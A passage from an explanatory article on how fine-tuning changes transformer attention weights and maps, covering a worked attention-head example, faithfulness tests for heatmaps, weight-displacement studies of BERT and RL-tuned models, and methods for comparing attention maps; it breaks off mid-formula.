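# How fine-tuning changes attention in transformers, and whether attention scores still explain the model

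## Attention scores, projection weights and what counts as an explanation

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image as a sequence of patches. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now build on it. A transformer's central operation, attention, updates the vector that represents each token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions computed afresh for every input. These proportions lie between 0 and 1 and are easy to extract. Developers often colour a text or an image by them and present the resulting heatmap as the reason for the model's answer.

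Most models in use have been fine-tuned, meaning that an existing model was trained further on a task or on desired behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the projection weights, sometimes very little, and the model uses these weights to compute the attention scores shown in a heatmap. Judging a heatmap from a fine-tuned model therefore requires distinguishing the weights from the scores and testing whether the scores explain anything.

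### One attention head, worked by hand

The unit that does the mixing is the attention head. It receives one vector per token and multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token and divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query. The result is the attention logit. A softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This yields positive numbers that add up to 1, the attention scores, and the head sums the value vectors in these proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the computation is:

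Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by √d because they tend to be large for long vectors. If the d components of each vector are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Large logits push the softmax into a range where gradients almost vanish.

In this example, the three tokens of "the plot drags" have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). W_Q doubles the second coordinate, W_K leaves vectors unchanged, and W_V doubles the first coordinate. To update "drags", the head uses the query (1, 2). Since d is 2, √d is about 1.414.

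| Token | Key | Query · key | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.140 | (2, 0) |
| plot | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.284 | (0, 1) |
| drags | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.121 | 8.342 | 0.576 | (2, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is 0.140 × (2, 0) + 0.284 × (0, 1) + 0.576 × (2, 1) = (1.432, 0.860). A fourth learned matrix, W_O, turns this sum into the head's output. If W_O flips the sign of the second coordinate, the output is (1.432, −0.860). The three scores form one row of the head's attention map, the table of all its attention scores for one input. The other two rows belong to "the" and "plot".

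The layer then adds the output to the old vector of "drags", which gives (2.432, 0.140). This addition, called a residual connection, carries a token's own information up through the layers whatever the attention scores are, and attention maps do not show it.

Real models run many heads in parallel. In the original transformer, each layer has eight heads, with queries, keys and values of length 64, and W_O combines their joined outputs into a single vector of length 512. A small feed-forward network with its own residual connection then processes each token separately. The encoder has six such layers. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "drags" contains some information from "plot". A score in a late layer therefore measures how much one position draws on another, and only indirectly how much the model uses the word at that position. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues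 (2019) say this mixing of inputs is probably why attention scores in general do not explain predictions faithfully.

### Projection weights and attention scores

The four matrices are the projection weights. Training changes them directly, and they stay fixed once training ends. The attention scores exist only while the model processes an input. Suppose that a word with the vector (3, 0) replaces "the" in the example. Its product with the query of "drags" is 3 instead of 1, and the row of scores becomes 0.401, 0.198 and 0.401. The score of "plot" drops by almost a third, although the projection weights and the vector of "plot" have not changed.

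Fine-tuning can also change a head's weights without changing its attention map. For given incoming vectors, the scores depend only on W_Q and W_K, which make up the query-key circuit. W_V and W_O make up the output-value circuit, which determines what the head passes on. Suppose fine-tuning left the query-key circuit unchanged but changed W_V so that it sent (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (−2, −1). The value of "drags" would then be (0, 0), so "drags" would add nothing to the head's output, even though a heatmap would still colour it darkest, at 0.576.

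In the literature, "attention weights" can mean either attention scores or projection matrices. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses "self-attention weights" for the scores, while *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses "attention weights" for the projection matrices, the only weights it adapts. A finding that attention weights hardly change during fine-tuning could therefore be about either, and a small change in one doesn't imply a small change in the other.

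### From random numbers to a fine-tuned model

Training starts with random numbers in every matrix. Pre-training adjusts them using a large body of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning adjusts them again for a narrower purpose. Much of the evidence on how training changes attention comes from BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). It is small by 2026 standards, and anyone can download it and inspect its weights.

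BERT was pre-trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It had to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens, most of them hidden, and judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. The smaller version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of length 768 and 110 million parameters. About 28 million of these parameters are projection weights (four 768 × 768 matrices in each layer), which are the same for every sentence. The attention scores are computed separately for each sentence, and a sentence of 20 tokens has 144 attention maps of 400 scores each, or 57,600 scores in all.

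BERT adds two artificial tokens to its input, and both matter for reading these maps. The classification token, CLS, comes before every input, and the separator token, SEP, marks where one sentence ends and another begins. For a classification task, Devlin and colleagues feed the final vector of CLS into a new output layer, which has only 1,536 weights when there are two classes. Fine-tuning trains this layer from scratch while adjusting all the existing parameters, typically in three passes over the labelled data.

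The usual labelled data are the GLUE tasks, a collection of nine English sentence-understanding tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing datasets:

- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MRPC and QQP ask whether two sentences or questions mean the same, and STS-B how similar two sentences are.
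- MNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WNLI what a pronoun refers to.

The training sets range from 634 examples (WNLI) to 393,000 (MNLI), a spread worth remembering when results differ by task.

Kovaleva and colleagues separated the contributions of pre-training and fine-tuning on seven of these tasks. On SST-2, pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning reached 49.1% accuracy, which is about chance. Fine-tuning from random weights reached 80.5%, and fine-tuning from the pre-trained weights reached 92%. On QNLI, fine-tuning from random weights stayed at about chance (49.5%), while fine-tuning from the pre-trained weights reached 84.4%. Most of what a fine-tuned model can do on such a task may therefore depend on its pre-trained weights, and the same could be true of its attention maps.

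### Kinds of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning, as with BERT, updates every parameter. A variant that takes less compute freezes some layers and trains the rest. If the frozen layers are the lowest ones, including the layer that turns tokens into vectors, their attention maps for a given input stay the same as in the pre-trained model. The attention maps of a frozen layer above a trained one can change, because the trained layer changes the vectors that reach it.

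Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, freezes all the original weights and learns an addition to selected matrices. It replaces a matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r can be as low as one or two. For one of BERT's 768 × 768 matrices and r = 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of the 589,824 that full fine-tuning would adjust. B starts at zero, so training begins with the pre-trained model unchanged. The restriction limits how many independent directions the change can take but not its size, so a LoRA update can in principle move a matrix further than full fine-tuning does.

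LoRA seems to lose little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, averaged 87.2 on eight GLUE tasks when LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 when full fine-tuning trained 125 million. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) describe LoRA as one of the best-performing parameter-efficient methods. Hu and colleagues report a version for GPT-3 that adapts only the query and value matrices, which changes both the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit.

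Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its training signal. The model generates an output and receives a score, which may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more probable, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to all parameters or through LoRA, so knowing that it was used isn't enough to determine which matrices changed.

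### How heatmaps came to serve as explanations

Researchers were reading attention scores as explanations before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) added an attention mechanism to an English-to-French translation system and plotted its scores as a grid of grey squares, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The bright squares mostly followed the diagonal, except where French reverses the English word order, as in "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne". The researchers took these plots to show which English words were more important in generating each French word. This interpretation had some merit for translation, because a bilingual person can check whether the aligned words correspond.

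*Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) extended the practice to image captions, presenting highlighted regions as what the model "sees". Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of their design. By then people were also reading attention this way in classifiers, where there is no alignment to check it against. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review in which attention highlights the word "waste". They deny that this shows "waste" produced the verdict. Their paper started a dispute, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on how one defines explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the dispute would not end soon.

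Part of the appeal is the format. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, point out that highlighted text is easy to read but treats each token separately, so it cannot show syntactic relations or dependencies between distant words. They also use "attention map" for highlighted text from any method, including relevance propagation, which passes the prediction's score backwards through the layers to give each token a share. Two pictures that look alike may therefore show quite different quantities. Even a picture of true attention scores depends on how someone chose to reduce BERT's 144 maps to one colour per word.

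### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion tests

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the prediction, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

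Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, yet no heatmap would contain anything about how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, according to whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

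What remains is to treat the heatmap as a claim about which tokens mattered and to test the claim on the model. DeYoung and colleagues formalised two deletion tests for this. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness is p for the full text minus p for the text without the highlighted tokens. Sufficiency is p for the full text minus p for the highlighted tokens alone. For a review that a model classifies as negative with probability 0.90, the results might be:

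Comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 (highlighted words removed)
Sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 (only the highlighted words kept)

The heatmap does well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency here. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and sufficiency near zero means that those words alone are nearly enough to produce it. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a *low* value is good.

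Attention scores are continuous, so a tester must also decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens and compare the result with a random ranking. On film reviews, the tokens that the prediction depended on were best identified by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random rankings. But attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked as relevant, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random rankings. The order did not reverse in this way on every dataset, and the scores came from a single attention layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, so they do not apply directly to BERT's own heads.

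Deletion also has weaknesses. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that it may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, may remove useful context, and tests only one kind of dependence between explanation and prediction. If a review loses its main words, for example, the model's confidence may fall just because the remaining text hardly reads like a review. Sun therefore treats the tests as specific diagnostics, to be interpreted alongside other properties of the explanation.

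### What to check before believing a heatmap

A developer who has fine-tuned BERT on film reviews might have a heatmap in which "drags" is the darkest word. The developer should first check whether the colours show attention scores or the output of another method, and which layers and heads they come from. It also helps to compare the heatmap with one from the pre-trained model, because a pattern that was there before fine-tuning may have little to do with judging films. Chance affects fine-tuning too, through the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples, so the developer should check whether a second run with equal accuracy highlights the same word. The last check is to delete "drags" from the review. If that lowers the probability of "negative" no more than deleting "the" does, the heatmap, however plausible, gives no reason to think that "drags" produced the prediction.

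## Measuring how far the weights move, from random initialisation to the fine-tuned model

An attention heatmap from a fine-tuned model may mostly reflect pre-training. Comparing the projection weights before and after fine-tuning gives a first indication of whether it does. Fine-tuning moved these weights only slightly in BERT and in large models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. In one small transformer, however, it moved every attention matrix further than pre-training had, so the common claim that fine-tuning barely moves the weights holds only in some cases.

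### Five measures of distance

Let W₀ be a weight matrix before a stage of training and W₁ the same matrix afterwards. Researchers report the displacement between them in five main ways:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries.
- The Frobenius displacement, ‖W₁ − W₀‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between two long lists of numbers.
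- The relative displacement, ‖W₁ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖, divides the Frobenius displacement by the norm of the starting matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The angular distance is the angle between the two lists divided by 180 degrees. It is 0 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles.
- The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries that moved by more than a chosen threshold.

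A matrix with the entries 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2 has a Frobenius norm of 0.5. Each of the three changes below has a Frobenius displacement of 0.1 and a relative displacement of 20%, but they differ on the other measures.

| Change | L1 distance | Angle | Entries that moved by more than 0.06 | Entries that moved by more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 9.6° | 25% | 25% |
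| Every entry moves 0.05 away from zero | 0.20 | 4.2° | 0% | 100% |
| Every entry grows by 20% | 0.18 | 0° | 25% | 100% |

The L1 distance and the Frobenius displacement both grow with the number of entries, so a bigger matrix shows a bigger distance even if each weight moves by the same amount. Dividing by the starting norm corrects for this but works poorly when training starts from small random values, because a matrix can then move by many times its starting norm. The angle doesn't measure changes in scale. If training doubled W_Q, the angle would be zero, but every attention logit would double. In the worked example of "the plot drags", the score of "drags" would rise from 0.576 to 0.768. The share of weights counted as changed depends on the threshold and can be anything from 0% to 100% for the same update.

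All five measures also treat each matrix separately, but the attention logits depend on W_Q and W_K together. Training could rotate a head's queries and keys in the same way, which would move both matrices a long way without changing any attention scores.

### BERT turned by at most five degrees

In an early study of BERT, *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on eight of the GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI, and compared its 768 × 768 attention matrices with the pre-trained ones. For scale, they also measured the distances between random matrices, and between random and pre-trained matrices.

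| Comparison | L1 distance | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two random initialisations | 16.7 to 20.0 | 0.5 |
| Random initialisation and pre-trained BERT | 40.9 to 41.9 | 0.5 |
| Pre-trained BERT and fine-tuned BERT | 0.1 to 3.3 | 0.001 to 0.027 |

An angular distance of 0.027 is 4.9 degrees, and 0.001 is about a fifth of a degree. These angles also set a lower limit on the relative displacement, because a matrix that turns by 4.9 degrees must move by at least 8.5% of its norm.

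The table's value of 20.0 for two uniform random initialisations fits the largest sum of absolute differences in any single column of the weight matrix. The sum over all 589,824 entries would be about 14,000, so anyone who repeats the measurement that way can expect numbers hundreds of times larger than the published ones.

To compare initialisation with pre-trained BERT, Radiya-Dixit and Wang drew fresh random matrices instead of using the values from which BERT's own training had started. Two unrelated matrices of this size are almost always at right angles, so the value of 0.5 is little evidence of how far pre-training turned the weights. The low values for fine-tuning don't have this problem, because they come from comparing two stages of the same model.

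The weights moved farther with longer training. They moved least on RTE, which had 234 update steps, and most on MNLI, which had 36,816. MNLI had 157 times as many steps as RTE, but the weights moved only about 30 times as far.

W_V and W_O (which the paper labels W_D) changed considerably more than W_Q and W_K in every layer. W_V and W_O form the output-value circuit, and attention maps do not show changes to it. Radiya-Dixit and Wang also fine-tuned BERT on MRPC with W_K fixed at its pre-trained values. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 89.1, compared with 89.4 when W_K was trained too. At least on that task, fine-tuning seems to require little change to W_K.

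Good solutions can also lie far from the pre-trained weights. In another experiment, the researchers left the pre-trained values alone and learned only which to set to zero. BERT could solve the tasks with little loss of accuracy when up to 40% of its weights were set to zero, and many of these versions were quite distant from the pre-trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning stays close to the pre-trained weights because it takes relatively few small steps.

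### Large models moved far less under reinforcement learning

For large language models, the distance depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared successive released versions of several open models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their norm. That is nearly twice the minimum that BERT's largest angle implies. Two long stretches of pre-training moved them by 37% to 38%. Five runs of reinforcement learning, which started directly from the pre-trained model, moved them by only 0.06% to 0.15%.

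Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar gap in Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it further on about 27 billion tokens, including much mathematics, code and science, in a stage they call mid-training. Mid-training moved the weights by 17.5% of their norm, while the reinforcement learning that followed moved them by 0.03%, or 580 times less.

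*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook by Verma (2026), gives separate figures for the attention matrices. In a model with 14 billion parameters, 200 steps of reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning produced a relative change of 0.00114, or about 0.11%. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 100 steps with LoRA produced a relative change of 0.000168, or about 0.017%. The first change is almost seven times as large, but LoRA may not be the only reason, since the LoRA run also used a larger model and half as many steps.

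Even these small displacements can matter a good deal for what the model does, so a model whose weights have moved by only 0.1% may not behave as it did before. Shiromani measured how strongly an update changes the predicted next-token probabilities, compared with random weight changes of the same size, and calls this ratio leverage. The two stretches of pre-training had a leverage of about 1, so on average they affected the predictions no more than random changes would have. Supervised fine-tuning had a leverage of about 5, and reinforcement learning between about 400 and 1,500. Supervised fine-tuning may still have changed the predictions more in total, because it moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as reinforcement learning did.

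### How the threshold makes a subnetwork appear

Some researchers have instead described the effect of reinforcement learning as a large change to a small part of the model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a "subnetwork" of roughly 5% to 30% of the parameters, spread over nearly all layers and matrices.

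They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Later studies used other thresholds and reached quite different results:

| Study | A weight counts as changed if it moved by more than | Share unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00001 | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken* | 0.1% of the larger of its two values | 36% to 92% |
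| Runwal and colleagues | 1% of its own value | 93.5% to 96.0% |
| Verma | 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix | 100% |

The studies also use different models, but their different thresholds alone could explain much of the disagreement. In the full fine-tuning run that Verma measured, the attention weights typically moved by about 0.11% of their standard deviation. A threshold of 1% is about nine times that, so unsurprisingly no weight crossed it. Verma concludes that the change consisted of a great many tiny shifts, with no separate subnetwork.

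Runwal and colleagues could still find that about 5% of the weights had changed by more than 1%, because their threshold depends on each weight's own value and weights close to zero cross it easily. Suppose that the entries of a matrix follow a normal distribution around zero and that training moves every one of them by 0.06% of the standard deviation. None of these changes comes near Verma's threshold, but 4.8% of the entries are so small that the change exceeds 1% of their value. In Granite-3.3, the feed-forward matrices moved by 0.06% of their norm, and Runwal and colleagues counted 4.9% to 5.4% of the weights in those matrices as changed. A uniform update would have been enough to produce this figure, though the agreement doesn't prove that the update was uniform.

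Rounding can also stop weights from moving. Developers usually store large models in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near a weight w, neighbouring bf16 numbers lie between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart, and rounding removes any update smaller than half that gap. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, notes that an update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004.

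If the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) works directly on bf16 numbers, these small updates are lost permanently. When Shiromani trained a small model this way, between 36% and 99% of its weights could not move, and the share was highest at the lowest learning rate. Many developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small updates can add up. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used such a copy in reinforcement learning, and still more than 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step. The rounded weights changed gradually, as each accumulated enough updates to reach the next bf16 number.

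Rounding a finished model's weights can also hide some of the changes made in training. Shiromani repeated the preference training of a released model, OLMo-2-1B, with a 32-bit master copy of the weights. After he rounded the result to bf16, about 48% of the weights were identical to those of the starting model, the same share as in the released version.

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, so that updates would be too large to be rounded away. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't think rounding fully explains the sparsity, though, because their training software kept its running totals in 32-bit precision. They also compared five reinforcement-learning runs that had started from the same model but used different data and methods. For W_Q in one middle layer, the sets of changed weights had an average overlap of 0.58 (the number of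 weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either), against 0.43 expected by chance. The larger updates therefore tend to affect the same weights across runs, even if many weights that look unchanged have moved a little.

### Sparse updates can still have full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had nearly full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum in the four models they checked. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. An update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, if training changed only the diagonal of a 768 × 768 matrix, the update would affect 0.13% of the entries but act in all 768 directions. A LoRA update, by contrast, has low rank but need not be sparse.

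Full rank is weak evidence that a change is large or important, because even a tiny component can raise the rank. Rounding could also raise it, since rounding alters individual entries without a simple pattern. In a more informative test, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all weights outside the subnetwork frozen. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full fine-tuning, so the updates below the original threshold were apparently not needed for this result.

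They also compared the weights of these two models. With preference training, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. The full agreement is weak evidence that the models are similar, because at learning rates this low, a threshold of 0.0001 may be too coarse to tell either model from the one they both started from.

### Value and output matrices led again, but narrowly

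Does reinforcement learning favour the same matrices as the fine-tuning of BERT? Runwal and colleagues counted the weights in each matrix that had changed by more than 1% of their own value:

| Matrix | Granite-3.3 | Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| W_K | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| W_V | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| W_O | 5.6% | 7.2% |

W_V and W_O changed most among the attention matrices of both models. In Granite-3.3 they changed only slightly more than the other attention matrices, and one of the feed-forward matrices changed by 5.4%. Nemotron-H has only four attention layers, and most of its other layers use different components, one of which changed by 17.4%, far more than W_V or W_O.

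The threshold may also count more weights as changed in matrices with small entries. If W_V has smaller weights than W_Q, the same absolute step will change more of W_V's weights by over 1% of their value. These counts agree with the BERT result, but comparing displacements would be more direct.

### Small transformers that moved a long way

The clearest counter-example is *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* by Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026). They recorded the actual random starting weights of small transformers and tracked them through pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, the models learned to fill in masked parts of the input, using only the task's own data, for 200 passes. In fine-tuning, they learned the labels for 100 passes.

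They published the displacements for two image tasks, in which the model receives each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. CIFAR10 asks which of ten classes a small picture belongs to, and PathFinder asks whether a line connects two points. The models are tiny, with roughly 100,000 and 800,000 weights in their layers. The Frobenius displacements of the attention matrices in the first layer were:

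| Matrix | CIFAR10, pre-training | CIFAR10, fine-tuning | PathFinder, pre-training | PathFinder, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 24.5 | 49.6 | 127.6 | 54.2 |
| W_K | 25.9 | 77.9 | 172.0 | 54.3 |
| W_V | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| W_O | 12.2 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR10, fine-tuning moved all four matrices further than pre-training had, and the same was true in the other two layers. On PathFinder, pre-training moved these four matrices further. The raw numbers are hard to compare across the two tasks because the PathFinder matrices have four times as many entries. For W_Q, the typical change per weight during fine-tuning was 0.77 on CIFAR10 and 0.42 on PathFinder.

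The relative displacement and the angle can be calculated from the published norms. After pre-training on CIFAR10, W_Q had a norm of 25.5, and fine-tuning moved it by 194% of that norm and turned it by about 54 degrees. On PathFinder, the norm was 127.8, and fine-tuning moved W_Q by 42% of that norm and turned it by about 24 degrees. The smaller angle is still five times the largest that Radiya-Dixit and Wang found in BERT.

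The order of the matrices also differs from BERT. In the first layer, fine-tuning moved W_Q and W_K further than W_V and W_O on both tasks. In the last layer, the order was reversed. The larger movement of W_V and W_O in BERT therefore does not hold for fine-tuning in general.

### Useful attention came from pre-training, even where fine-tuning moved it further

Pre-training raised accuracy from about 50% to 72% on CIFAR10 and from 67% to 85% on PathFinder. To find out which weights were responsible, Coser and colleagues used single-layer models. They kept only W_Q and W_K from the pre-trained model, set all other weights to random values, and then trained the whole model on the labels. This model reached 60.7% on CIFAR10, compared with 60.3% when they kept all the pre-trained weights and 48.6% when they kept none. Keeping everything except W_Q and W_K gave 50.2%.

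In these one-layer models, the benefit of pre-training came almost entirely from the query-key circuit. After pre-training, tokens attended mainly to their neighbours, whereas random weights had spread attention almost evenly. On a simpler artificial task, the individual entries of W_Q and W_K still looked nearly random after pre-training, and the pattern was visible only in their product. This is a good reason not to rely on distances between single matrices.

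Without pre-training, the labels taught the model little of use about where to attend. Coser and colleagues trained models from random weights and kept all attention matrices frozen at their random values. Accuracy stayed the same on three tasks:

- ListOps, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists (40%).
- Retrieval, which asks whether two documents are similar (78%).
- Text, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative (65%).

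Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. PathFinder was the only task where accuracy suffered, falling from 67.2% to 50%, which is chance. The results for the first three tasks come from single runs, and those for the other two are averages of five runs.

This result is awkward for anyone reading heatmaps, because a film-review classifier of this kind would compute its attention scores from untrained matrices and still be as accurate as one whose attention had been trained. It would not be a good classifier, though, since pre-training raised accuracy on Text to 89%. The experiment is a warning about models trained from labels alone, and it does not show that a pre-trained model can do without attention.

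Coser and colleagues use a simplified model to offer a partial explanation. Their classifiers average the vectors of all tokens before choosing a label. Attention is spread evenly at the start of training, so if one token attends a little more to some position and another attends a little less to it, the average stays the same. At that point, the labels therefore provide no signal for learning such a pattern. Filling in masked parts does provide a signal, because the model must get each position right separately. This argument applies to averaging and may not carry over to BERT, which classifies from the CLS token's vector.

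### When fine-tuning barely moves the weights

The measured displacements run from a few hundredths of a percent to almost twice the norm:

| Model and stage | Parameters | Learning rate | Length of training | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 0.0000005 | 1,000 steps | 0.0003 |
| BERT, fine-tuning on GLUE | 110 million | 0.00002 to 0.00005 | 234 to 36,816 steps | at least 0.003 to 0.085 |
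| Granite-3.3, mid-training | 8 billion | 0.00005 | 25,000 steps | 0.175 |
| PathFinder model, fine-tuning (first W_Q) | 0.8 million | 0.0005 | 100 passes | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 model, fine-tuning (first W_Q) | 0.1 million | 0.001 | 100 passes | 1.94 |

The learning rate probably explains most of this range. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. The random starting weights of the CIFAR10 model have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a weight can move that far in about 70 steps. At the learning rate used for reinforcement learning on Granite-3.3, a weight of 0.02 would need at least 40,000 steps in the same direction to double, and the run had 1,000 steps.

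Displacement also grows with the number of steps, but less than proportionally, because many steps partly cancel out. In the pre-training of Olmo-3, Shiromani found that doubling the number of steps increased the displacement by only about 30% over much of the range he measured. Learning rate and number of steps together can explain the contrast within Granite-3.3, where mid-training used 100 times the learning rate and 25 times the number of steps of reinforcement learning.

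The evidence on model size is weaker, because the tiny models moved furthest but also had the highest learning rates and trained for many passes. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights of Olmo-3 by 15% to 16%, so displacement is not always small in a large model.

The training data may also affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changes few weights because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, much as in reinforcement learning, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged instead of 69.8%).

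It is therefore reasonable to assume that fine-tuning barely moves the weights of a pre-trained model when the run is short and the learning rate is low, particularly with reinforcement learning. The assumption is unsafe for a small model trained for many passes, and for a model of any size after a long supervised stage. A developer who has both sets of weights can check by computing the relative displacement of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in every layer. It is also worth computing the displacement of the product of W_Q and W_K in each head.

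## Comparing attention maps before and after fine-tuning

Even small changes in the projection weights can change where a head attends, so a developer has to compare the attention maps themselves to find out whether fine-tuning altered them. In BERT, attention changed most in the last layers. It is much harder to show that a changed head has anything to do with the task, and the studies that tested this had mixed results.

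### Compare head by head and average last

The developer runs the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, none of which were used for fine-tuning, and saves every attention map. Both models split a text into the same tokens, so a head's two maps for that text are the same size. The developer computes the similarity of the two maps for each head and each text, then averages over the texts. For the smaller BERT, this gives a grid of 144 averages, one per head. *DeformAr* (2025) uses this procedure for models that find names in Arabic and English text.

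Averaging attention scores across heads before comparing the maps can hide changes. For example, if fine-tuning raises the score of "drags" from 0.2 to 0.6 in one head and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 in another, the average of the two heads is 0.4 both before and after.

Some tools compare the models on one sentence at a time. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) starts from the CLS token in BERT's last layer and traces the highest attention scores back through the layers, with one colour for each model. In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model linked the question word "what" to the words that answered the question, and the pre-trained model did not. With 144 maps to search, a viewer will probably find some link that looks sensible, so an example like this needs checking against the average over many texts.

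### Cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of scores. If A and B are the maps of one head before and after fine-tuning, it is:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√Σ Aᵢⱼ² × √Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two maps are identical. It can't be negative, because attention scores are never negative, and it can be well above 0 even for two unrelated maps. Rows in which one token receives nearly all the attention count for more than rows with evenly spread attention, because the formula multiplies and squares the scores.

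Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the maps row by row and treats each row as a probability distribution. Let P and Q be the same row before and after fine-tuning, and let R be their average:

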